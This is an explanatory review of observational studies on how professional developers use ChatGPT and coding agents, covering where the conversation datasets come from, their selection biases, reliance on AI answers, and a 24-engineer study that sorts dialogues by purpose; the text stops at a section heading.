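# How professional developers use ChatGPT beyond code generation: what observational studies show about tasks, reliance and checking

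## What the studies observe and why the kind of task matters

Most software developers now use artificial intelligence at work, and ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, was one of the first AI tools to reach them in large numbers. Since 2023, researchers have collected developers' conversations with chatbots and sorted them by what the developer wanted. Finished code is only part of what developers ask for. In *Beyond Code Generation*, Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2024) studied one working week of ChatGPT use by 24 engineers, who asked for guidance more often than for ready-made code.

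That is less odd than it sounds, because writing code takes up less of a developer's week than outsiders tend to assume.

### What fills a developer's week

In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in their last five working days. Meetings and other communication took the most time, about 12%. Coding took about 11%, debugging (finding and fixing faults) about 9%, designing systems about 6% and reviewing colleagues' code about 5%. The rest went to activities such as writing documentation, answering customer support tickets, security work and setting up their computers for development. The developers would have liked to spend about 20% of the week coding. These figures are the developers' own estimates, from one company during a security drive, and only 8% of those invited responded.

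Other studies get quite different numbers, largely because of how researchers ask and what they count. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reviews several such studies, including two industry surveys that put coding at 16% and one study that exceeds 60% by also counting debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). The percentages are therefore uncertain, but under any of the narrower definitions developers spend most of the week on other work, and a chatbot that can discuss anything in words might help with much of it.

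Developers usually divide software work into stages. In planning, they decide what the software should do and what to build first. In design, they decide which parts the system will have, where it will store its data, and how those parts will communicate. In implementation, they write and fix the code. In testing, they run the software, by hand or with small programs written for the purpose, to check whether it works as intended. The stages don't always follow a strict order, and a developer fixing a small fault may go through all four in an afternoon.

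A team keeps a project's files, and the history of every change to them, in a repository. An issue is a note attached to the repository. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, an issue can be a suggested improvement, a task or a question. A developer who takes on an issue changes some files and saves the changes as a commit, a checkpoint in the project's history that anyone on the team can return to. When the work seems ready, she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her commits into the version everyone shares. Colleagues then carry out a code review, in which they read the changes, ask questions and may require corrections before accepting them.

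### Chatbots, editor assistants and coding agents

Suppose a shop's ordering program crashes whenever a customer enters a foreign address. A developer using a chatbot pastes in the error message and the code she thinks is causing the crash. The chatbot has no other information about the program. She then has to judge its answer, fit it into her program and run the result.

An editor assistant is a chat assistant inside the program where a developer writes code, and it can read and edit the project's files. The developer no longer has to guess which lines to copy, and the assistant can put a correction directly into the right file for her to review.

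A coding agent carries out a task over many steps. The developer describes the fault, and the agent searches the files, runs the program, reads the error, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The developer may receive a finished change. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, mainly distinguish tools that propose text, which a person must then place and run, from tools that operate the computer. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) also explains that the editor selects the relevant material for an assistant in advance, whereas an agent can search for its own.

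These tools developed quickly. GitHub previewed Copilot in June 2021 as an autocomplete tool that suggested the next line or function. ChatGPT added conversation in November 2022. According to Quispe and Xu's chronology, developers in mid-2023 could choose among many completion and chat tools, none of which could open a second file or run a test unprompted. Products such as Cursor and later versions of Copilot then brought chat into the editor, and *Programming by Chat* (2026) describes how it could then work across a whole project.

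Agents needed better models than those available in late 2023, when the best one tested resolved 1.96% of a set of real GitHub issues. By May 2025 the leading model resolved more than 70% of a similar, hand-checked set. Devin, an early commercial agent, appeared in March 2024. Mass-market products followed between November 2024 and June 2025, including agent modes in Cursor and Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that agents now also open pull requests in the background while the developer does something else, and that the same agent may ask permission for every change or work unattended in the cloud, depending on its setup. A product's name is therefore a poor guide to how much a person was involved in producing the result.

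Developers still use the older tools alongside the newer ones. More than 30,000 people answered the 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users work with coding agents and 63% with chatbots, so at least 29% use both. Editor assistants are harder to count separately because products have grown from one kind into another. For example, Stack Overflow lists GitHub Copilot, which 59% use, as an agent.

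Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part, and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. JetBrains, which sells code editors and AI tools for them, surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly. Both surveys show that agents are widely used, but the 24-point gap between two large surveys in the same year is a reason to seek other kinds of evidence for more detailed claims.

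### Asking, watching and testing

Researchers can use a survey to ask thousands of people in many countries about their habits and opinions, and it is the only practical way to learn what people think of their tools. But the results depend on what people remember and are willing to report.

An observational study records what people do when they use the tool as they choose, through saved chats, logs or screen recordings. It can show what a group of developers typed, in what order and how often, including things they would not have thought to mention in a questionnaire.

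Researchers use experiments to find causes. *The Evolution of Empirical Methods in Software Engineering* (2019) defines a controlled experiment as one in which researchers change one thing, randomly assign people to conditions, keep everything else constant and measure the effect on the outcome.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes two studies of developers using Cursor. In one, an experiment, sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects. They estimated that the AI had made them 20% more productive, but timing showed that their tasks took 19% longer. A survey of the same developers would therefore have reported a gain. The tools were from early 2025, so the 19% figure is no guide to the agents of late 2026. The other study observed 19 developers working on 33 issues. Some gave the agent a whole issue in a single request, while others split it into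 pieces and worked through them with the agent, a difference that timing alone would not have shown.

Observational studies have two weaknesses. The first is that they don't establish what caused a result. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on GitHub and found that in the month a developer first used Claude Code, the number of programming languages she worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 a month before. The agent may have made this possible, but a developer who has already decided to write something in an unfamiliar language also has a good reason to install an agent that week, so Quispe and Xu call their result an association. Task counts have the same problem. If developers who mostly ask for explanations also produce better code, the explanations may have helped, or careful people may ask more questions.

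The second weakness is that a record of behaviour doesn't show what the developer was thinking. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which recorded ten developers working with a coding agent, acknowledges that someone may read closely without touching the mouse, or leave a window open while looking elsewhere. People may also work differently when they know they are being watched. A saved chat shows even less, because it ends with the answer and doesn't show whether the developer used the code unchanged, rewrote it or threw it away.

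### Relying on an answer

Research on reliance examines what people do after an AI answers them. Relying on an answer means acting on it, for example by pasting in the code or following the advice. This behavior is separate from trust, which is an attitude. A developer can thoroughly distrust a chatbot and still paste in its code because she wants to finish work for the day.

Researchers commonly define over-reliance as accepting a wrong output or delegating a task to the machine when one should not, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) includes both in its definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds the opposite error, under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Someone who avoids both errors can tell good advice from bad and acts accordingly.

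For software work, it is more useful to define over-reliance narrowly, as acting on a wrong answer that a reasonable check would have caught. Careful engineers miss some faults no matter who wrote the code, so counting every missed fault as over-reliance would include cases of bad luck. The narrower definition also separates asking the AI first from failing to check its answers. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) found that software engineers in its sample generally checked what the AI produced, but increasingly turned to it for information before documentation or colleagues. That habit may or may not be wise, but it is not over-reliance in itself.

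Oversight is what people do to direct, check, correct or stop an AI's work. With a chatbot, this mostly means reading the answer, trying it and writing back when it fails. An agent that acts by itself needs more oversight. For example, developers can let it use some tools freely, require it to ask each time before using others, and forbid the rest.

How hard it is to check a chatbot's answer depends on the task. In the first of two invented cases, a developer asks for a line of code that converts a date from the American to the European format. The answer calls a function that does not exist. She pastes it in, runs the program, and within seconds gets an error message identifying the line. Because running the program exposes the mistake, she relies on the wrong answer for less than a minute.

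In the second case, she asks how an online shop should store its orders. The chatbot recommends keeping each order as a single block of text because that is simple and quick to build. She follows the advice, but it is wrong for this shop, which will later need to search its orders by product. The code she builds on this design runs and passes every test, so nothing in the program reveals the mistake. A colleague might notice it in review if the reasoning comes up. Otherwise, the problem appears a year later, when fixing it requires a slow and expensive rewrite and perhaps nobody remembers where the idea came from.

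These two cases are deliberately extreme. Plenty of bad code runs without errors and gives wrong results, and some design advice is easy to test with a quick trial. A team may also argue about a design for weeks but approve a hundred lines of code with little review. The cases therefore don't show that advice is dangerous and code is safe, but they do suggest that a count of tasks could help in judging risk. If developers mostly ask for guidance, error messages and automatic tests may catch fewer of the AI's mistakes than one would expect from thinking about code alone.

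Developers say that checking matters to them. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and only 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. These answers are developers' own accounts of when they trust AI. Only a record of their behaviour could begin to show whether they look harder at answers that nothing else will test, or accept them because no error message appears.

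## Collecting conversations, and whose work is missing from them

The companies that run chatbots have the fullest record of how developers use them, but outsiders cannot read it. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) attributes the lack of access to privacy and the companies' intellectual property. Researchers instead ask employees to hand over chats, search the web for chats that people have posted, or offer a free chatbot and keep what people type. A few work inside a large company and can use its logs.

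Each method reaches some developers, and some kinds of work, more easily than others. When this makes a sample differ from the group the researchers want to describe, statisticians call it selection bias. It is a serious problem for any study that reports what share of conversations involve each kind of task. If a method tends to miss requests for advice, the study will overstate the share of requests for code, however carefully the researchers sort the conversations afterwards.

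### Chats that developers hand over or post

The most direct way to collect conversations is to ask developers for them. Khojah and colleagues obtained 130 chats from their 24 engineers, who had signed consent forms and used ChatGPT for their ordinary work. The engineers saved the chats as web archives, which preserve the whole page. The researchers chose this format to stop the engineers trimming what they sent, but an engineer could still have left out or deleted an entire chat.

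Company rules affected which conversations took place and could be collected. Some employers forbade staff to use generative AI for code or for requirements, which are written statements of what the software must do. One test engineer could not ask ChatGPT to help analyse requirements because the information had to stay inside the company. Other participants were unsure what their employer permitted and were cautious. A low count of requirements work in such a study may therefore reflect the employers' rules more than the engineers' needs. A large advantage of the method is that the researchers knew each participant's job and could ask afterwards what they thought of the answers, which is rarely possible with chats found in public.

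In late May 2023 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users create public links to their conversations, and developers started pasting these links into their projects. Xiao, Treude and colleagues (2024) built the *DevGPT* collection by searching GitHub and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, for these links nine times between July and October 2023. They found 4,733 links to 3,794 different conversations, because people had posted some links in more than one place. The collection contains 29,778 prompts and answers. Zhong and colleagues later listed 29,778 as the number of conversations in DevGPT, almost eight times the actual number.

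People usually post a link because they want someone to read it. According to *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (2025), 82.8% of the ChatGPT links shared on GitHub came with a description, rising to more than 99% in commits. *What Developers Ask to ChatGPT in GitHub Pull Requests?* (2025) found that developers typically used ChatGPT's technical explanations as arguments in review discussions or to justify changes they had made. Developers have little reason to post an hour-long chat that made no progress, or one that reveals they don't know something basic, because either would make a poor argument.

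The content of shared conversations also varies widely with where the link was posted. In the October 2023 data from Xiao and colleagues, 692 links from commit messages still opened, and 674 of those conversations (97%) contained code. Of the 234 working links in Hacker News comments, only 44 (19%) led to conversations containing code. Depending on which part of the collection she read, a researcher could conclude that developers nearly always get code from ChatGPT or that they seldom do. More than half of all the links came from code files, and only 301 came from pull requests.

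### Chats typed into a free chatbot

Researchers who run their own chatbot don't have to rely on the conversations people choose to post. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, and offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Visitors needed no account but had to agree twice to the collection and release of their chats. The first full release has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, on any subject. When the researchers ran a classifier on a sample of 1,000, it labelled 6.7% as coding and 61.9% as help with writing.

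CodeChat is the programming part of a later, larger release of WildChat. Zhong and colleagues started from 3.2 million conversations, running to July 2025, and kept those in which at least one answer contained a block of code labelled with its language. This left 587,568 conversations, or 18.4%. The rule is easy to repeat, but it selects conversations by their answers. If a developer asks whether an online shop should keep its orders in one table or two, and the chatbot replies only in ordinary sentences, the rule excludes the conversation. CodeChat therefore cannot show how often developers want advice and how often they want code.

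The filter also lets in conversations that may have little to do with software work. It doesn't consider who is typing, so a student's homework counts if the answer includes code. JSON, a format for storing data, is one of the two most common "languages" in the collection, at 20%. This may be connected with automated requests. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, noticed that much of WildChat's traffic late in the period looked automated, with huge numbers of requests built on the same template, for example to translate a text or pick out the names in it. They discarded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this, but CodeChat keeps conversations for almost another year. A program that asked for its results in JSON could pass the filter as a developer seeking help, although Zhong and colleagues don't estimate how often this happened.

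The human visitors were unusual too. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with the logs of about 12,000 people using Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot, and found that WildChat's users mostly resembled Copilot's most active ones. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which studies the first WildChat release, speculates that technically minded people are more likely to come across a chatbot on Hugging Face. It adds that a free service with no login may also attract people with less money, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who want to see what forbidden material they can get out of a model. An engineer whose employer pays for an AI tool has little reason to use WildChat's chatbot. Zhong and colleagues accept that their list of topics describes this population and can't be generalized to all developers.

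### Histories stored beside the code

Some tools save conversations automatically. SpecStory exports a developer's chats as text files in the project's folder, and anyone can read them if the developer uploads the folder to a public GitHub repository. *Programming by Chat* searched for these files on 4 March 2026. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results for a search, so the study split its search by the dates in the file names. It then removed 3,512 duplicates. One developer had repeatedly backed up the same histories, and removing the copies cut that developer's sessions from 2,474 to 444. The study also excluded 1,705 sessions with agents such as Claude Code, because those logs mix the developer's messages with the output of the agent's tools. The final collection has 11,579 sessions from 899 developers who used Cursor or GitHub Copilot.

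Because the export is automatic, these developers had less opportunity to pick out their successes than people who post a link. *Programming by Chat* makes this argument and cites the many unresolved failures in the sessions as evidence. The argument is persuasive about the choice of chats. But developers first chose whether to publish the project at all, and that choice probably matters more for who is in the sample.

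In this collection, 67.3% of the repositories had a single contributor, and the median repository had 15 commits over four active days. Most of this is personal work at an early stage. Companies generally keep their code in private repositories, so the sample includes little of the work that takes up much of a professional's week, such as changing code that a colleague wrote years ago or getting a change past a reviewer. The proportion of one-person projects is about the same across public GitHub, so a larger search of the same kind would have the same problem.

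SpecStory's files don't consistently show images the developer attached, or whether she clicked to accept or reject the assistant's edit. Most text logs have the same gap, as do saved ChatGPT chats. If she later writes that the code still fails, that shows she tried it, but if she doesn't mention it again, it could have worked or failed.

A log can show more if it is tied to the code itself. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who have installed a tool made by Entire.io, which launched publicly in February 2026. The tool records sessions with coding agents, stores them in the repository, links them to commits, and works out which committed lines came from the agent and which from a person. By September 2026 the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories, up from 205 repositories in the first release that April.

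Developers have to choose to install such a tool, and those who have done so are early adopters. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The collection's make-up is also changing fast, with Claude Code's share of sessions falling from 85% in April to 69% in September. Over the same months, the share of agents' code that ended up in commits rose from 44% to 59%, possibly because the agents improved or because different people were using different tools.

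### The sessions nobody recorded

If a developer throws away everything an agent wrote, the log of that session never reaches the repository. SWE-chat therefore loses some of its worst sessions, and Baumann and colleagues calculate how much this could matter. They had a language model rate the success of each recorded session from 0 to 100, and the mean was 73.2. Suppose that abandoned sessions make up a share *a* of all sessions, recorded and unrecorded together, and that every one of them deserves a zero. The recorded sessions are then a share 1 − *a* of the total, and the mean over all sessions is:

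(1 − *a*) × 73.2 + *a* × 0

If *a* is 10%, the mean falls to 65.9. At 20% it is 58.6, and at 30% it is 51.2.

With 18,000 sessions recorded, 2,000 would have to be missing to make up 10% of all sessions, and about 7,700 to make up 30%. The logs don't show which share is closer to the truth, so the calculation tests how sensitive the average is to missing sessions but doesn't establish the real average.

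Zero is also a harsh score for an abandoned session, because a developer may discard an agent's code after reading it showed her a better way to write her own. If the abandoned sessions were scored 40 on average and made up 20% of the total, the mean would be 66.6, not 58.6. That is still a fall of seven points, which is large enough to matter to anyone comparing two tools by their average success.

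The same gap could distort a count of tasks. Suppose a developer spends a session asking an agent how a software library works, and decides not to use it because of the answers. She has received useful advice but has nothing to commit, so her session probably goes unrecorded too. If so, SWE-chat undercounts advice that leads people to leave their code unchanged.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem for one type of agent, GitHub's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's own machines. In public repositories, anyone can see each of its runs, including failed ones, so the researchers could collect 363,624 tasks from 40,565 repositories without asking developers to install anything. (A task is roughly what SWE-chat counts as a session.) The researchers regard SWE-chat as biased towards successful outcomes because developers must commit its logs.

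Their own collection has other gaps. It covers only public repositories that at least ten GitHub users have starred, or bookmarked, and only about 2% of the repositories they examined had used the cloud agent. GitHub's own Copilot agent carried out nearly all the runs. The collection excludes agents that developers run on their own computers, where much of the back-and-forth takes place.

### Logs inside a company

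A company can observe work that never reaches a public repository. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) used logs from Google's internal code editor to study a feature called Transform Code. A developer selects some lines, types a short instruction such as "simplify this", and gets back a proposed change that she can accept or discard. The editor logs her decision and the typing, deleting and pasting that follow, so Google's researchers could see whether she altered a change after accepting it.

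The logs cover four weeks, from 27 January to 23 February 2025. Nam and colleagues kept only developers who had used the feature at least 24 times in that period, to leave out people who were just testing it with prompts like "hi". But 24 was the median, so the rule excludes nearly half of the users. Those excluded would include anyone who gave the feature a fair trial, found it unhelpful and went back to editing by hand.

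Even logs this detailed don't show what a developer wanted. If she makes two requests about the same lines within ten minutes, she may be unhappy with the first result or have moved on to something else. The researchers read about 130 pairs of requests from the same part of the code and found that around half were for different tasks. The logs also can't show how often Google's developers wanted advice, because Transform Code only edits code and they would have to ask for advice elsewhere.

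### Matching the source to the question

The table sets out what each collection is suited to and what it mostly misses.

| Source | Questions it can help answer | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chats from recruited employees, Khojah and colleagues | What do engineers in known jobs ask for in a working week, and what do they think of the answers? | Tasks that employers forbid; most of the profession, since the sample is small |
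| DevGPT, Xiao and colleagues | Which conversations do developers show to others, and where do they post them? | Chats that nobody wanted to share |
| CodeChat, Zhong and colleagues | When a chatbot's answers include code, what are the conversations about and what faults does the code have? | Advice given without code; users' jobs; what happened to the code |
| SpecStory histories, *Programming by Chat* | How does a conversation with an editor assistant develop from one message to the next? | Company projects; whether the developer accepted an edit |
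| SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues | How do developers direct and correct agents, and how much of the agents' code do they commit? | Abandoned sessions; private code |
| AgentLogs, Richards and colleagues | What do cloud agents do when they succeed and when they fail? | Agents on developers' own computers; private code |
| Google's Transform Code logs, Nam and colleagues | Do developers accept an edit, and do they change it afterwards? | Requests for advice; occasional users; other companies |

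None of these sources can show the mix of tasks across the whole profession. Comparing several of them helps, but less than their number suggests, because DevGPT, the SpecStory histories, SWE-chat and AgentLogs all draw mainly or entirely on public GitHub repositories. Even if all four agreed, their results might not hold for private company work, which none of them includes.

### What other researchers can recheck

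Outsiders cannot read the two collections closest to ordinary company work. Khojah and colleagues withhold their chats because publishing them might identify participants or break non-disclosure agreements with their employers. They do publish each chat's label, so other researchers can redo the counts but can't check whether the labels are correct. Nam and colleagues cannot release their full dataset because it contains Google's proprietary code.

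Other companies are no more open. Richards and colleagues describe a Microsoft study that reports only totals and averages for 13.5 million Copilot conversations. They also describe TraceLab, a public collection of logs from 43 developers' coding agents. Its makers removed the prompts before release, so nobody can sort the sessions by what the developers wanted.

The public collections are easier to check, although privacy and copyright restrict some of them too. Before releasing WildChat, Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and email addresses, and replaced each user's IP address with a code. They warn that someone could still use the codes and browser details to link conversations by the same person. Baumann and colleagues follow a similar procedure for SWE-chat, also remove passwords and access keys, and include only repositories whose licences allow redistribution.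 Most of the repositories in the SpecStory sample have no such licence, so *Programming by Chat* publishes its analysis code and the program that gathered the chats, but not the chats themselves. Anyone who collects them again will miss whatever developers have deleted since March 2026.

The studies also differed in what developers had agreed to. Khojah and colleagues' engineers signed up for a study, and WildChat's visitors accepted a notice saying that researchers would collect and publish their chats. SWE-chat's developers chose to log their sessions in public but did not volunteer for research. Richards and colleagues did not seek consent from individual developers and relied on GitHub's policies, which allow people to gather public data. That is also why their collection includes so many failures. If asked, some developers would have refused, and those whose sessions had gone badly might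 well have refused more often.

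## Sorting conversations by purpose: 24 engineers over one week

After collecting conversations, researchers still have to decide what the developer wanted from each one. Khojah and colleagues did this by hand for their 24 engineers, and they describe the procedure in enough detail that a reader can try it on the engineers' own prompts.

### The engineers and their week

The researchers contacted 12 software organisations in three European countries and held a short training session on how ChatGPT works, what it can do and where it fails. Forty-two people from ten organisations then registered, of whom 25 started the study and 24 finished it. The paper doesn't explain why 17 people never began. They may have been busy, but if most of them saw no use for ChatGPT, the results describe a group keener on it than the companies' staff as a whole.

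Of the 24 participants, 13 were developers or software engineers, five were managers, three were testers, and three designed or ran systems. Seven worked for the same large automotive company, so that employer's habits and rules considerably influenced the totals.

Each participant took part for five working days between March and July 2023. They all used GPT-3.5 because everyone had access to it. As of late 2026, that model is several generations out of date. At the end of the week, they filled out a survey about how useful ChatGPT had been, how much they trusted it, and when it had worked well or badly.

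A single chat can cover several topics, so the researchers split the 130 chats by hand into 208 dialogues, each a run of consecutive prompts and answers on a similar topic. They dropped 28 that were chit-chat or unrelated to software engineering. The remaining 180 average seven or eight per person, or about one and a half per working day. According to the researchers, many participants were still experimenting with ChatGPT, and probably few depended on it.

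Because the unit of counting is the dialogue, five quick questions on unrelated topics count five times as much as an afternoon spent on one difficult program. Counting prompts would give long dialogues more weight.

### A decision tree with four questions

Khojah and colleagues sort the dialogues into three purposes. In artifact manipulation, the engineer wants ChatGPT to produce or change an artifact, which can be any work product, such as code, a test or a plan. In expert consultation, she wants guidance on a work problem and will carry out the solution herself. In a training dialogue, she wants to learn about a subject. (It has nothing to do with training an AI model.)

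The researchers adapted these categories from Walton and Krabbe, who had classified dialogues between people. Three of the researchers separately labelled some of the chats, compared their labels over three meetings, and had particular trouble telling consultation from training. To settle such cases they drew up a decision tree:

1. Is there a practical problem? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 4.
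2. Does the user want advice or guidance on how to do something? If so, the dialogue is expert consultation. If not, go to question 3.
3. Is the user asking for an executable solution? If so, the dialogue is artifact manipulation. If not, it is expert consultation.
4. Does the user's understanding develop during the dialogue? If so, the dialogue is training. If not, it is expert consultation.

Participant 21, a software engineer at a consultancy, pasted in code and wrote "Rewrite this in functional Java 8". The answers to the first three questions are yes (there is a practical problem), no (the engineer isn't asking how to do the rewriting) and yes (the result should run), so this is artifact manipulation.

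Participant 12, a game developer, asked "What is a good data structure to use for" a particular purpose. A data structure is a way of organising data inside a program. The developer again has a practical problem, but this time wants advice, so the second question is enough to classify the conversation as expert consultation.

Participant 1, a software tester, asked ChatGPT to "describe API as simple as you can". An API is the set of commands through which one program uses another. The tester had no specific fault to fix, so the tree leads straight to the fourth question. In the next few prompts, the tester asked how to test an API, which of two testing tools to choose, and how to write tests in one of them. The researchers took these questions as a sign of growing understanding and labelled the dialogue "training".

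Participant 14, a manager, asked what kanban is (a method of tracking work on a board). This was also a request to learn something, but the paper gives it as an example of expert consultation, presumably because a single question and answer show no development. A person who learns all she needs from one reply can't have a training dialogue under this rule. Training dialogues were the longest of the three kinds, and the fourth question must be part of the reason.

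Three of the tree's five endings are expert consultation, so the category includes dialogues that fit neither of the others as well as requests for advice. The paper doesn't report how many dialogues reached it by each route. The order of the questions also makes this label more likely, because a dialogue in which a developer asks how to do something while hoping for code to paste in is classified as expert consultation at question 2. Participant 11 typed only "align text left blender python" (Blender is a 3D graphics program), which doesn't show whether the developer wanted an explanation or a line of code.

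Two of the researchers labelled all 180 dialogues in joint sessions, so they could discuss the hard cases. They therefore produced no independent labels to compare, and the paper reports no inter-rater agreement, a measure of how often separate coders give the same label.

### Guidance came first, even during coding

Expert consultation accounted for 112 dialogues (62.2%), artifact manipulation for 57 (31.7%) and training for 11 (6.1%). Of the 24 engineers, 22 consulted ChatGPT for expertise at least once, 17 asked it to produce or change something, and 5 had a training dialogue. The researchers also recorded which stage of development each dialogue belonged to.

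| Purpose | Planning and analysis | Design | Implementation | Testing | No clear stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact manipulation | 6 | 1 | 34 | 4 | 12 | 57 |
| Expert consultation | 5 | 5 | 69 | 12 | 21 | 112 |
| Training | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| All | 14 | 8 | 104 | 19 | 35 | 180 |

When writing and fixing code, the engineers asked ChatGPT for guidance about twice as often as they asked it to do the job. In the table, 69 of the 104 dialogues during implementation (66%) were consultation, compared with 43 of the other 76 (57%). The five managers and three testers in the sample, who may have had no code to write, therefore don't seem to explain why consultation led.

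Only 34 of the 180 dialogues (18.9%) were artifact manipulation during implementation, the study's closest measure of requests for code. The count is approximate because engineers may have asked for test code in some of the four artifact dialogues in the testing stage, and the 34 include requests to repair or tidy existing code.

Khojah and colleagues also counted dialogues by what the engineers wanted, which can differ from what they got. If ChatGPT answers a how-to question with a working example, the dialogue still counts as consultation. A collection such as CodeChat, which keeps a conversation if an answer contains code, could include many dialogues that would count as consultation in this study.

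Consultation dialogues averaged 2.47 prompts, artifact manipulation dialogues 3.12, and training dialogues 4.00. The average doesn't represent artifact manipulation dialogues well because their lengths varied so much, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.86. Most were short because the engineers either quickly got what they expected or gave up. A few were much longer because the engineers repeatedly tried to make ChatGPT give a source for its answer.

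### What the requests looked like

Khojah and colleagues divide the three purposes into nine subtypes. They don't count how often each subtype occurs, so the examples show the range of requests but not which types were common.

In some artifact dialogues, participants asked ChatGPT to create something from scratch. Participant 7, a product manager at a medical startup, asked for a complete working process for a team of two developers, including which meetings to hold each week. In other dialogues, participants supplied something to change. Participant 6, for example, pasted in code with its error message and asked for a fix. Requests to fix faults usually included an error message, while requests to refactor included a requirement, such as using a certain library.

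Brainstorming also counts as artifact manipulation, because the researchers use "brainstorming" for requests that should produce several usable alternatives. Participant 18, who planned products at the automotive company, asked for user stories about connecting two phones to a system. A user story is a short statement of something a user wants to do with the software, which a team can put straight into its plans. The last subtype is side tasks, such as organising files or improving the wording of documentation. Participant 1, for example, asked for 20 codes, each with four numbers and two letters.

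The 57 artifact dialogues include user stories, meeting plans and made-up codes, so the 31.7% is not the share of "code generation". The word "executable" in the third question of the tree must therefore mean something loose, like "ready to use".

In some expert consultations, engineers wanted the steps for solving a problem. Participant 6 asked how to make a web application perform an action in only one of several open browser tabs, and received instructions. Other engineers wanted information they might have found in a forum or a long article, such as commands for git, the program most teams use to record a project's history. When participants wanted help with a decision, they often asked for several recommendations and then told ChatGPT to choose the best one for their situation, although it had only the details they had typed.

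The researchers think ChatGPT mostly replaced a colleague or a web search in these consultations. It may have got engineers to an answer sooner, but it didn't let them solve problems that had been beyond them. The researchers didn't time anyone, so the time saving is the participants' impression.

Training dialogues took two forms. Some people started with a broad question, then asked about details in the answer. Participant 9 asked how to automate testing, then what a testing framework is, then how to configure one called JUnit. Others learned from examples. Participant 18 asked what belongs in a software roadmap, a plan of what a team will build and when, then asked for sample goals, metrics, features and release schedules one after another.

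Training is hard to distinguish from consultation even in the published examples. Participant 3, a test engineer at the same company as Participant 1, asked for a good approach to testing APIs and then which programming languages suited the tools in the answer. The researchers classified this as decision making, a kind of consultation, but classified Participant 1's similar questions about APIs and testing tools as training. They may have had good reasons in the full text of the chats. But there were only 11 training dialogues, so moving three or four between the two categories would change the training count by about a third. Consultation would still be by far the largest category.

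### What made ChatGPT useful to them

The researchers also wanted to explain why some participants found ChatGPT more useful than others did. They read each person's chats in chronological order alongside that person's survey answers, and drew up a framework of what shapes how useful a user finds ChatGPT and how much she trusts it. The framework centres on the purpose of the dialogue. It also includes internal factors, such as how the user writes prompts, how much context she gives and what she expects, and external factors, such as the law, her company's rules and the limits of the chatbot's knowledge.

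The study is a careful reading of 24 people's experience, but it doesn't test whether any one factor has the effect the framework attributes to it. Participants rated the whole week because rating every dialogue would have interrupted their work. So the paper links purposes to good or bad experiences by comparing people who mostly used ChatGPT in different ways, and some of those groups are tiny.

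About 75% of participants found ChatGPT helpful for learning new concepts and 62% for making better decisions. They split evenly on whether it reduced repetitive work. Fewer than half thought it helped them stay focused or start discussions with teammates.

These answers varied with what people had used ChatGPT for. Those who mainly asked it to explain code or error messages found that it cut down repetitive tasks but didn't help them concentrate. People who had it produce artifacts were happy with simple ones and first drafts. Participant 13, a developer in e-commerce, said it had great difficulty with large systems, where the right answer depends on a lot of context.

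The amount of context mattered more to the engineers' experience than the phrasing of their prompts. Those who typed keywords found ChatGPT as useful as those who wrote full sentences. The paper also reports that full sentences got more accurate answers, but this is best read as an impression, because the paper says its analysis did not focus on accuracy.

Engineers who asked ChatGPT for a new artifact rarely described their requirements and constraints well enough. When they wanted an existing artifact changed, they had to paste it in, which gave ChatGPT the most important context, and they tended to find the results more useful. Some engineers told ChatGPT that an answer didn't fit what they had described, for example because refactored code no longer compiled, and soon abandoned the dialogue.

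Expectations also affected how the engineers used ChatGPT. Newcomers often tested it with questions unrelated to their work or ones they could already answer. Those who expected perfection found mistakes, decided it was no use for their job and soon stopped using it. Sceptics also tended to withhold context that might be sensitive, which probably made the answers worse and gave them another reason to be sceptical. People who expected some errors adapted by using it for what it did well.

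A few participants worried that ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021. Software tools and libraries change, so a correct answer for an old version may fail on the current one. Web search and newer models have since reduced this problem. Khojah and colleagues expected that a better model would help with the complex artifacts GPT-3.5 handled badly. They also expected that engineers might manipulate artifacts more with chat tools inside the code editor, because those tools can collect context automatically. The 62% therefore describes the use of one kind of tool in 2023 rather than a lasting fact about what engineers want from AI.

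The researchers also saw ways ChatGPT could waste time. Some participants kept rewording a prompt, hoping for perfect code, when they could have fixed a small defect by hand. Others asked ChatGPT questions that a colleague should have answered, and a confident reply may have made a discussion with the team seem unnecessary.

### Trust was lowest where mistakes were easy to see

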